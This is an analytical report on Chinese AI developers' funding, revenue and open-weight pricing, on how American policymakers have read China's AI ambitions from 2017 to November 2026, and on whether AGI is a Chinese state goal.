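Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, before OpenAI or Anthropic had gone public. Zhipu raised HK$4.35 billion ($560 million) and MiniMax HK$4.8 billion ($620 million), according to China Innovation Watch. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) cites Rhodium figures showing that Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025, and 179 billion yuan from listings and private investors in the first eight months of 2026. DeepSeek's first funding round supplied more than a quarter of the 2026 total, and the two January listings about 5 percent.

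More listings are planned. Moonshot has reportedly filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong. DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's technology-focused STAR Market, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Semafor reported that Zhipu wants to list in mainland China as well and spend the proceeds on AGI. If these listings succeed, ordinary shareholders will help pay for China's AGI research.

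Investors already expect a great deal of growth from Chinese AI companies. According to Rhodium, they value Zhipu at 46 times its annual revenue, Moonshot at 50 times and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August.

The STAR 50 index then fell 43 percent between late July and late November, according to a New York Times report cited in Stan (2026), *China’s AI financing gap*. In the week of that report, Anthropic raised more than $80 billion by listing its shares, according to 聯合新聞網's *屋漏偏逢連夜雨 紐時：大陸發展AI雄心正遭遇資金困境*. That is about three times what the four Chinese developers had raised between January and August.

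### A tenth of the American revenue

Analysts usually measure these companies by annual recurring revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Rhodium puts the total for seven Chinese developers at $10.7 billion, using figures from March to August 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* summarises a separate October report on six of them, which found that they earn about 10 percent as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

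Estimates of individual companies' AI income mostly agree. ByteDance earns about $4 billion a year from AI, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Zhipu $1.6 to $1.8 billion, Moonshot $1 billion and MiniMax $0.8 billion. The exception is DeepSeek, for which Rhodium estimates $0.5 billion and Epoch about $1 billion. By comparison, Anthropic earns about $65 billion and OpenAI about $40 billion. According to *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, a summary of Epoch's report by the journalist 张, the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to their models. They leave out most of what AI adds to advertising or other cloud services, so the two companies' total income from AI is higher.

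Chinese AI revenue covers less than 8 percent of the year's capital spending. The equivalent figure for the United States is 13 percent, based on $105 billion in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic and $800 billion in capital spending. Including other American developers would raise it. The Chinese mismatch is worse, as Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, argues, but companies in both countries are building far ahead of their revenue. Neither percentage measures profit or loss, because the data centres also serve other customers and will last for several years.

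Some Chinese revenue is growing very quickly. Zhipu's rose about twentyfold between January and August 2026, from $74 million. Over roughly the same months, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.5 times from $30 billion, according to Epoch AI (2026). The $75 billion they added is about seven times total Chinese revenue.

### How open weights and low prices reduce income

When a developer releases a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to it without paying the developer. On 26 August 2026, for example, Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and offered the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where users choose among competing hosts. Twelve rival hosts were selling it a day later, and 26 by mid-September, eight of them at lower prices than Zhipu. In 20 days, Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 percent, and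 the volume it served fell by 70 percent even though total use of the model grew 17 percent.

Epoch estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models. Moonshot has tried to use its licence to collect some of what other companies earn from its models. The licence for its Kimi K3 model requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a commercial agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot is reportedly asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3. It is unclear whether Moonshot can enforce the licence, because the law has not settled who, if anyone, holds copyright in a model's weights.

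Price competition lowers income further. A task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on Chinese models, $1 to $2 on OpenAI's high-end models and $2 to $4 on Anthropic's, according to Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026) reports that Chinese models handle 46 percent of the text processed on OpenRouter, while Anthropic handles under 15 percent but receives more than half of the money. Developers who use OpenRouter are not typical customers, but these figures show that a model can be widely used without earning its maker much.

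Consumers don't bring in much revenue either. In the first nine months of 2025, only about 6 percent of the users of MiniMax's apps paid, and the apps' gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) was 4.7 percent. About 5 percent of ChatGPT users pay, so Chinese users are no less willing to subscribe, but they pay less. A standard plan for MiniMax's video generator costs as little as 55 yuan, about $8, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus.

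Zhipu's higher-margin business was installing custom models for government bodies, state companies and banks. This work brought in 74 percent of its revenue in 2025, at a margin of nearly 49 percent. Zhipu has since cut it to under 14 percent of revenue because each installation needs its own staff and upkeep. The company had courted the state as a customer more visibly than any other developer, but it has moved towards ordinary cloud services.

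### From weak income to the next training run

A developer can pay for training from gross profit, new investment or loans. The gap between Chinese and American laboratories looks wider when measured by gross profit than by revenue. Zhipu's gross margin was about 26 percent in the first half of 2026, so at its August revenue it would have roughly $0.4 billion a year left for research, staff and training. Anthropic, with a gross margin of about 65 percent, would have about $42 billion, which is about 100 times as much as Zhipu on 40 times the revenue.

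Selling more access also takes chips away from research. DeepSeek uses more than 70 percent of its compute for training, which leaves less to serve paying customers. Within weeks of going public, Zhipu had to look for partners to share computing power, according to Antena 3's *Nici măcar giganţii AI ai Chinei nu-şi dau seama cum să facă*.

An AI laboratory can keep running at a loss if investors are willing to cover it. Zhipu lost almost $700 million in 2025, but Epoch AI notes that Anthropic, on its own optimistic projection, expected to lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion. Investors covered Anthropic's loss because they expected its revenue to grow. Low income therefore limits a Chinese developer mainly by making investors less willing to pay for the next model. Investors can still overlook low income, as they did when DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in 2026 on revenue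 of a billion dollars or less. Even so, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models".

### Whether money or chips is the tighter limit

Wright told the New York Times that financing "will be probably more decisive" than chip supply in the long run. In June 2025, however, RAND treated American export controls as a bottleneck that even massive state support would struggle to remove. Both claims could be right because they cover different periods.

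The evidence up to mid-2026 supports RAND's view. Rhodium Group itself reports that Tencent's capital spending fell gradually in 2025 because the company had trouble getting AI chips. When Chinese factories made more chips in 2026 and Nvidia's H200 became easier to get, spending across the industry doubled, which companies short of money could not have managed.

Wright's case is stronger for 2027, because the platforms have used up their free cash flow, share prices have dropped and planned spending is still rising. Start-ups are likely to run short of money before the platforms do, since the platforms can still issue bonds.

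The shortage of chips also makes the shortage of money worse. On the Chinese resale site Goofish, sellers have asked nearly $3 million for an Nvidia DGX B300 server, about eight times the American price. At such prices, an extra billion yuan buys much less computing power in China than in the United States. In November 2026 the American government also moved to stop Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which would push them further towards this expensive market.

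### Whether the state would replace private investors

State money already supports the hardware much more than the laboratories. Rhodium attributes about 25 percent of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026 to state funds and related bodies. In chips and servers, the state's share is 47 percent, and banks, most of them state-owned, provide another 14 percent. TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować* reports that Wright expects this to continue and thinks the government is unlikely to fund frontier laboratories directly.

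An association of central state-owned enterprises estimates a larger role for the state. Mint's *The brains who powered China’s surprising AI leap* reports that, by the association's count, AI received nearly half of all equity investment in China in the first half of 2026, and most of that money came from government-backed funds. The two estimates may be compatible if the association counts chipmakers and robot companies as AI.

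The Asia Society writes that DeepSeek's valuation rests partly on investors' expectation that the state will underwrite its long-term success. State investors took a larger share of its October round, when the STAR 50 index was falling, which fits that expectation. But other investors were still competing for a place in the round, so the state was not replacing them.

The withdrawal of foreign venture capital is a closer precedent, and state money replaced only part of what was lost. Replacing the laboratories' funding with state money would be expensive. The 179 billion yuan that four developers raised in eight months is about three times the announced size of the national AI fund. Beijing could find such a sum, but its existing funds would not be enough, so the top leadership would have to make a new decision.

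So far Beijing has preferred cheaper forms of help. Mint reports that it has relaxed its rules so that start-ups can list more easily. This brings in private savings at almost no cost to the budget, but works badly when share prices are falling. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* reports that a Party publication warned in late November against building data centres without enough demand. If private money ran out, the state would probably protect chipmakers first and let the weaker laboratories merge or close.

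## How American policymakers have interpreted China's AI effort

No public Chinese document contains an order to build AGI, and American officials have changed their account of what China wants several times since 2017. At first they feared that China would lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a national race to AGI. By November 2026 Congress was mostly concerned about chips reaching China and American companies relying on Chinese models.

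### From the 2017 plan to a "Manhattan Project"

The State Council's 2017 plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, turned these targets into forecasts. He told a security conference in Washington that the Chinese would catch up by 2020, be better than the Americans by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. He also pointed to the skill of Chinese programmers, and asked for a national AI strategy, more federal research money and easier immigration for scientists.

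American policymakers were already changing their view of China when the plan came out. A speaker in a Carnegie Endowment discussion dates the change to President Trump's first term, when officials came to see China as the only country able to displace the United States as the world's most influential. The Biden administration kept this view, and its 2022 defence strategy called China the "pacing challenge". Policymakers who held this view would take any Chinese technology target seriously, even without evidence that China could meet it.

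Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners made the claim more carefully, writing that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's AI leader within a decade if trends did not change, and that it was already a peer in many areas. Their argument rested on Beijing's plans and spending, Chinese research and the success of Chinese firms in applications such as surveillance, and had very little to do with AGI. They wanted Washington to raise non-military AI research spending to $32 billion a year by 2026, keep American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's, and work with the Netherlands and Japan to tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

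The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the US-China Commission) gave AGI top priority. Congress created it in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects American security. Commission member Mike Kuiken said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that it usually holds six hearings a year, each led by a Republican and a Democrat, and then sends Congress an annual report.

The commission's first recommendation in its November 2024 report was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. The commissioners wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which moves an order ahead of a supplier's other business. They offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI. They described Chinese progress and state backing across AI but did not identify a national programme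 aimed at AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but his statement repeated the claim rather than supporting it.

The Commission's priorities had shifted a year later, when it called for a large national initiative in quantum technology, as Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported. AI was listed alongside quantum as a field whose leader would gain economic and military advantages.

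### Chips and open models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open-weight model that performed close to the best American ones. One speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a House hearing that year called DeepSeek a back door to Americans' sensitive information. The speaker saw a "silver lining" in reports that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of American ones, because this meant Chinese developers still relied on American work. A report covered by CyberScoop presented the release as a warning that China could innovate quickly despite American restrictions. It recommended tightening chip controls, banning federal agencies from using Chinese models, and preparing for the controls to fail.

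In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House declared a race for "global dominance" in AI and compared it with the space race, but it set no AGI goal. The plan contains little about Chinese aims. It cites attempts by Chinese companies to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and China's rapid expansion of its electricity grid while American capacity stagnated. The White House expected the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards, so it proposed lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies and support for American open-weight models. It also proposed closer checks on where exported chips end up, and tests of Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

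In October 2025 the House Select Committee on China found that five makers of chip equipment had sold $38 billion of technology to China in the previous year, according to AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025). China accounted for 39 percent of their revenue. The committee inferred that China wanted a self-sufficient chip industry, and recommended extending export controls to all equipment that could make advanced chips in China. The committee's inference is one of the better-supported American readings, because the sales figures fit what Xi has said about self-reliance.

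Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a Select Committee hearing in April 2026 that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan (2026)). At the same hearing, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute described an "illicit campaign" to acquire American AI capabilities and use them for authoritarian ends (Mahmood (2026)). He also cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Both witnesses could be right, because a government can want American AI capabilities without wanting AGI.

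Trump administration officials have expressed both confidence and alarm about China's AI effort. In clips that Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played in June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

### The two reports of November 2026

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, includes a chapter on China's attempt to control the "AI stack", the layers from chips up to models. The commissioners concluded that Beijing was evading export controls to get advanced chips for its military, as Ta Nea's *Κίνα* (2026) reported. They judged Huawei's and Cambricon's chips inferior to Nvidia's. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026)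 reported that they also found continuing weaknesses in Chinese memory chips, manufacturing equipment and software, and a significant gap in computing power. Their evidence included Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Malaysia and other countries.

Radio Free Asia's *美国国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists the Commission's main AI recommendations. Chinese open-weight models would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited authorisation before use in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. Companies would have to disclose more about where their models came from. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to show that the sale did not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers. Two years earlier, the Commission had instead recommended a government-backed race to AGI.

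Two days later, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published the results of a seven-month investigation. They had collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and received classified briefings. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. The chairmen concluded that Beijing was distributing open-weight models as a strategy to make other countries depend on China.

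Their evidence for this came from usage data and Chinese texts. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that about 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

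The State Council's wording is good evidence that Beijing wants foreigners to use Chinese models. The claim about dependence rests more on the academy researchers, who have much less authority. Chinese companies would have commercial reasons to release their weights even if Beijing had no plan for dependence. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide use helps developers improve their models, which attracts more users. By March 2026, other developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family.

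The chairmen made 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported that the recommendations would ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported that the chairmen also proposed a "national American open-weight initiative" with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Uren thinks the domestic alternative is a great idea but finds the chairmen's report "a bit handwavy" about security, because any AI system could have hidden risks. He thinks the larger danger is that American laboratories fail to compete on price.

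The chairmen's strongest example of risk was cyber capability. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in critical areas. Their example implies that the United States still led by about five months. But that lead may give little protection, because anyone can download the Chinese model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

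In the foreword, the chairmen said America was "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing was using "stolen intelligence to close the gap". The important change for American policy is that China now appears as a fast follower that wants customers, whereas in 2024 the US-China Commission treated it as a rival in a race to AGI.

The older worry persists, though. On 2 December 2026, two analysts wrote in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, was central to the debate over American technology controls. Someone who expects that process to give the leader a lasting advantage will care about chips largely because of AGI.

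### Ambition, resources and capability

Much of the disagreement about these documents comes from mixing claims about ambition (what China's leaders want), resources (the money, people, electricity and chips available to them) and capability (what Chinese AI systems can do). Evidence about one of these is useful for judging the others, but does not settle them.

| Reading | Main evidence | Conclusion | What the argument still needs |
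|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, 2017 | Official targets (ambition) | China will lead by 2030 (capability) | A reason to expect China to meet its targets |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Plans, talent and spending (ambition and resources) | China could overtake within a decade (capability) | Evidence that China can turn these inputs into better systems |
| US-China Commission, 2024 | State backing and technical progress (resources and capability) | The United States must race for AGI (implies Chinese ambition) | A Chinese decision to pursue AGI |
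| House chairmen, 2026 | Cheap, capable models in wide use (capability), official texts | Beijing is creating dependence (ambition) | Evidence that companies release weights for this purpose |

In both earlier readings, policymakers inferred capability from ambition or resources. In the 2024 and House readings, they inferred what Beijing wants largely from what Chinese companies have achieved. That is risky in an industry where private firms do most of the work. DeepSeek's founder wants AGI, for instance, but his success is weak evidence that the Politburo does too.

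The US-China Commission's 2026 findings on chips distinguish these claims more clearly. The commissioners argued that China wants the best chips, that its own are worse, and that it remains well behind in computing power. These claims are compatible, and together they describe a country that is determined but seriously constrained by its hardware.

### Qian's six claims

In December 2026 Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, published a critique of what she calls the "but China" bundle, six common claims that Americans use to argue against slowing or regulating AI. Three concern the inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and the others concern commercial success, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy. She argues that people who make such claims often mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and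 single examples for the overall pattern.

The talent claim rests on well-known researchers who returned from the United States, such as Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to research Qian cites. Chinese laboratories are also smaller and pay about an eighth as much as American ones. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. These figures are good evidence against a general exodus to China, but weaker evidence about researchers who trained and stayed there, including most of the people behind DeepSeek.

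China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses nearly two-thirds of it and that China has less per person. The per-person comparison doesn't matter much, because a government planning large data centres would care about spare capacity and how fast it could build more. Her stronger argument is that electricity cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks.

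Qian disputes the usual claim that surveillance and state control give China more data. She argues that Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, and that closed platforms such as WeChat keep much of their data from other companies. Raw text also matters less than it did. She cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of general data, fell from 67 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent in late 2026. Post-training, which uses more specialised data and tasks, rose from about 5 to 55 percent. Chinese laboratories still buy specialised data from outside, which is consistent with the House committees' finding that American firms help to supply it.

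The remaining claims are that the United States leads in frontier models but China is ahead in something equally important. On this view, a slowdown would deprive the United States of its only advantage. Revenue is evidence against the claim that China leads commercially, since leading Chinese developers earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. The claim that China leads in open-weight models has stronger support because many Americans now use Chinese models, though popularity alone does not make a model more capable.

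Qian asks whether China's supposed advantages would let it overtake the United States during an American slowdown, and she concludes that most of them would not matter much. That question is narrower than whether China would start a national AGI programme. Even if she is right, Beijing could still launch one. Her critique is mainly a reason to think such a programme is less likely to be formidable.

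### The case for assuming more than the evidence shows

Defenders of the alarmed reading can answer that Beijing is secretive, and that underestimating it could do more harm than overestimating it. The Party took 15 months to reveal who led its new technology commission, so outsiders could easily miss a decision about AGI. The House chairmen make a similar argument, noting that Congress heard warnings about the Chinese network companies Huawei and ZTE in 2012, did too little, and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove their equipment.

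Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that Americans fixate on what gives them the lead today and overlook how China might use its own strengths as the technology changes. On this view, the estimate of a seven-month gap in model performance could be misleading even if it is accurate.

The argument about costs can be written down simply. Let p be the probability that China has, or will soon have, an effort able to overtake the United States. Let U be the cost of failing to prepare for such an effort, and O the cost of preparing when none exists. Preparing is worth it if

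p × U > (1 − p) × O, which is the same as p > O / (O + U)

If underestimating China would do nine times as much harm as overestimating it, preparing for a Chinese national AGI programme makes sense whenever the probability that one exists is above 10 percent. A policymaker can therefore reasonably prepare for such a programme even if it probably does not exist.

But O depends on the kind of preparation. It is small for better intelligence about Chinese data centres, so even a small probability justifies gathering it. O would be far larger for a crash programme to build AGI, especially if the programme led American laboratories to neglect safety. If O were half the loss from being caught unprepared, the threshold would rise to 33 percent. The calculation also assumes that American preparation leaves p unchanged, which is false if an American programme would provoke a Chinese one. The argument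 from secrecy therefore supports monitoring much better than it supports the 2024 proposal.

Another problem with the Huawei example is that the chairmen chose cases in which the warning proved right. Assessing how much weight such warnings deserve also requires counting the ones that did not come true.

### The German bomb

The original Manhattan Project began partly because scientists in the United States believed, mistakenly but with reason, that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany had Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists. It also controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and, from 1940, a heavy-water plant in Norway. In 1942 some of the project's scientists in Chicago believed that the Germans were ahead.

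Germany had the talent and many of the materials, but its leaders never committed to building a bomb. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German physicists continued a small reactor research programme. The Americans spent about $2 billion on their bomb programme and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

British intelligence officers had concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large-scale effort, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not treat the matter as settled. In November 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg which showed that the Germans had not even achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The project continued anyway. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, but nearly all his colleagues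 stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

The scientists inferred a German bomb programme from the country's talent and materials, much as some Americans now infer a Chinese AGI programme from China's engineers and power stations. They were not necessarily foolish to race, since they knew little about German work and a Nazi bomb would have been a catastrophe, so even weak evidence was enough to justify preparing. The more useful lesson may be that the Manhattan Project did not slow much when better evidence arrived.

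Groves could not examine anything that German physicists had built, but outsiders today can download and test the leading Chinese open-weight models. Beijing can still keep its intentions and any unreleased systems secret, but it can hide much less about China's general level of capability.

A few years later the Americans made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. In July 1949 the CIA judged mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one the following month. We can't infer from either case whether Washington is overestimating or underestimating China's AI effort.

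### Who gains from the race argument

Many people who describe a race with China would benefit from the policies they recommend. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted works, arguing that China could otherwise win. Jacob Helberg was advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military, when he and the other members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI programme.

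Cursor is a more recent example. According to Mint, it told the House committees that it might phase out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Its owner, SpaceX, develops the competing Grok models, so the change could also bring SpaceX business.

Companies can use the AI race with China to urge policymakers towards opposite policies on chip exports. AI laboratories that compete with Chinese developers gain from tight export controls. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that they push China to build its own chips. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race.

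The argument also helps people inside government. The US-China Commission's job is to look for security risks in the relationship with China, so it is likely to find many. Legislators can present a hard line as bipartisan. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of both parties pushed for stricter chip controls after the Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. The immediate cause was a scandal over Huang's relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The scandal raised fair questions about chips reaching China, but it added no evidence about Chinese AGI plans.

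These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they do not show that the claims are false. Nvidia's competitors may be right about chip controls even though they profit from them, and Schmidt may have been right to worry in 2017 even though he ran a technology company. People who want to slow AI down also have an interest, because their case is easier to make if China is far behind. Some people sincerely believe the race argument. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* describes policy discussions, some with technical staff at frontier laboratories, in which participants took for granted that China would never slow down. Such an assumption can shape what companies build even when the people who hold it are not trying to sell anything.

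## The view that AGI is already a Chinese state goal

Some analysts think Beijing adopted AGI as a goal years ago, and that outsiders miss this because they are looking for the wrong kind of project. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025, states this view most fully. William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources, and Huey-Meei Chang make a similar argument in a series of CSET papers based largely on Chinese scientific writing.

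### One strategy, several routes

According to Jamestown, the Party's AI strategy has two "inseparable pillars", frontier research and wide deployment. Deployment brings growth and political legitimacy now, while frontier breakthroughs could give China general AI under its own control. On this view, a deployment policy such as the AI+ plan is part of the AGI effort, not a sign that Beijing doesn't care about AGI. Under a "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products.

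*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds a technical reason to treat deployment and research as one effort. Embodied AI (具身智能) learns by acting through a robot, a vehicle or a simulated body. Language models learn from people's descriptions of the world, so they inherit human mistakes and have no experience to connect words to. A robot gets new data whenever it acts, and it can share what it learns with other robots. If this is a workable route to AGI, deploying robots in factories also contributes to AGI research.

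Many senior Chinese scientists believe that AGI is already a state goal. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University has written that embodied intelligence will push AI to the level of AGI. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of AI, names three routes to AGI: models trained on large amounts of data and compute, embodied models, and emulation of the brain. In 2024 China's standards library published a scale for grading embodied intelligence, with AGI as its top level. Counting only language models and the data centres that train them would miss much of this work.

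The most ambitious example is in Wuhan. According to CSET, a group led by Peking University set up an institute there in November 2022 to build a "large-scale social simulator" (大型社会模拟器). The simulator is a virtual society of millions of simulated people, based on data about individuals, groups and public services. Its developers want to use it to predict the effects of policies and monitor crowd movements. They also hope that AI will become more general by learning from this human activity. CSET expects Beijing to extend the project to other cities if it works, because China often tests a technology in one place first and has used Wuhan this way at least twice before.

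The argument about several routes usefully corrects the habit of counting language models, but it makes the claim about AGI very hard to disprove, because a government that only wanted better factories would also subsidise robots. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI, and that much of the research may only produce more useful robots. The number of academic papers they count is also modest. Tsinghua, the most productive institution, published 43 papers on embodied AI between January 2022 and September 2025.

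The evidence of central government support for the Wuhan simulator is weaker than it appears. CSET says that a January 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation confirmed this support, but the passage CSET quotes calls for realistic simulations with many agents and mentions neither Wuhan nor the simulator. CSET also calls the document a guide for AGI research, whereas the later paper on embodied AI translates the subject in the guide's title as "Explainable, Generalizable Next-Generation AI".

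### The wording of the national texts

The term at issue is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). It appears at least three times in national policy, and also in a Beijing city policy that used similar wording before the latest national plan did.

| Date | Text | Chinese wording | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | Data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI |
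| April 2023 | Politburo readout | 要重视通用人工智能发展 | Importance should be attached to the development of general AI |
| May 2023 | Beijing city measures | 探索通用人工智能新路径 | Exploring new paths to general AI |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | Explore development paths for general AI |

Jamestown describes AGI as rising steadily from a distant research interest in 2017 to an explicit policy goal in 2025. Its account of the start is inconsistent, because it quotes the term from the 2017 plan but later says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it. The plan does use the term, but *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) points out that it appears only once, as a topic for basic research.

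The 2023 sentence is the best evidence for Jamestown's case because it came from the Politburo, but Jamestown leaves it out. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* identifies the readout containing it as the Politburo's first to promote general AI. Official interest did not rise steadily afterwards. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* quotes an account of China's annual legislative meetings, which found that some delegates cheered for an AGI "moonshot" in 2023 but that most saw AGI as a distant goal in 2024. Jamestown reads Xi's April 2025 study session on AI as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, but Helen Toner noted in a DigiChina forum that the official summary did not mention AGI.

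The clause in the 15th Five-Year Plan is slightly weaker in Chinese than in EUCLERA's English version, which adds "actively" to "exploring". Beijing's city government had used the same verb, 探索 ("explore"), three years earlier, and in March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science, also called for exploring general AI through "multiple paths" (多路径). The plan therefore appears to reuse an existing formula. This fits Jamestown's claim that local ideas move up to the centre, and CSET's claim that China is keeping several routes open. But the formula did not become stronger as it moved up, and it still has no deadline, target or responsible agency.

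Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests two reasons for the caution. Beijing may doubt that making current models larger is the only way to more general AI, or it may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. Trivium calls the plan's mention of AGI the first explicit reference in a major national policy document, but this overlooks the 2017 plan.

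*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on an internet forum, finds it striking that AGI received less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. In the discussion that followed, the poster relayed the counterargument that five-year plans usually affect the promotion of provincial leaders, so even a short mention would commit resources. That may be true of targets such as growth or pollution, but it is hard to see how the Party could grade a governor on exploring paths to AGI.

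### AGI or general-purpose AI

Hannas and Chang say the Chinese term and "AGI" are interchangeable. In an interview with Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, they trace the Chinese term to the computer scientist Pei Wang, who proposed it for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. They add that Chinese documents often put "AGI" in brackets after the term.

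CSET's own translators disagree, writing in a note to their translation of Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, that Chinese writers usually use the term to mean a broadly capable form of AI rather than one that resembles human cognition. They therefore prefer "general purpose AI". Chan takes the same view of official texts. He finds that Beijing's 2023 measures cover the usual subjects of AI policy, such as computing power, data and applications, and give no sign that officials expect society to be transformed.

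Context sometimes makes the meaning of 通用 ("general") clear. In June 2025 the industry ministry called for the coordinated development of "general large models and industry-specific large models" (通用大模型和行业专用大模型). Here 通用 plainly means "not industry-specific", though Jamestown presents the call as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy.

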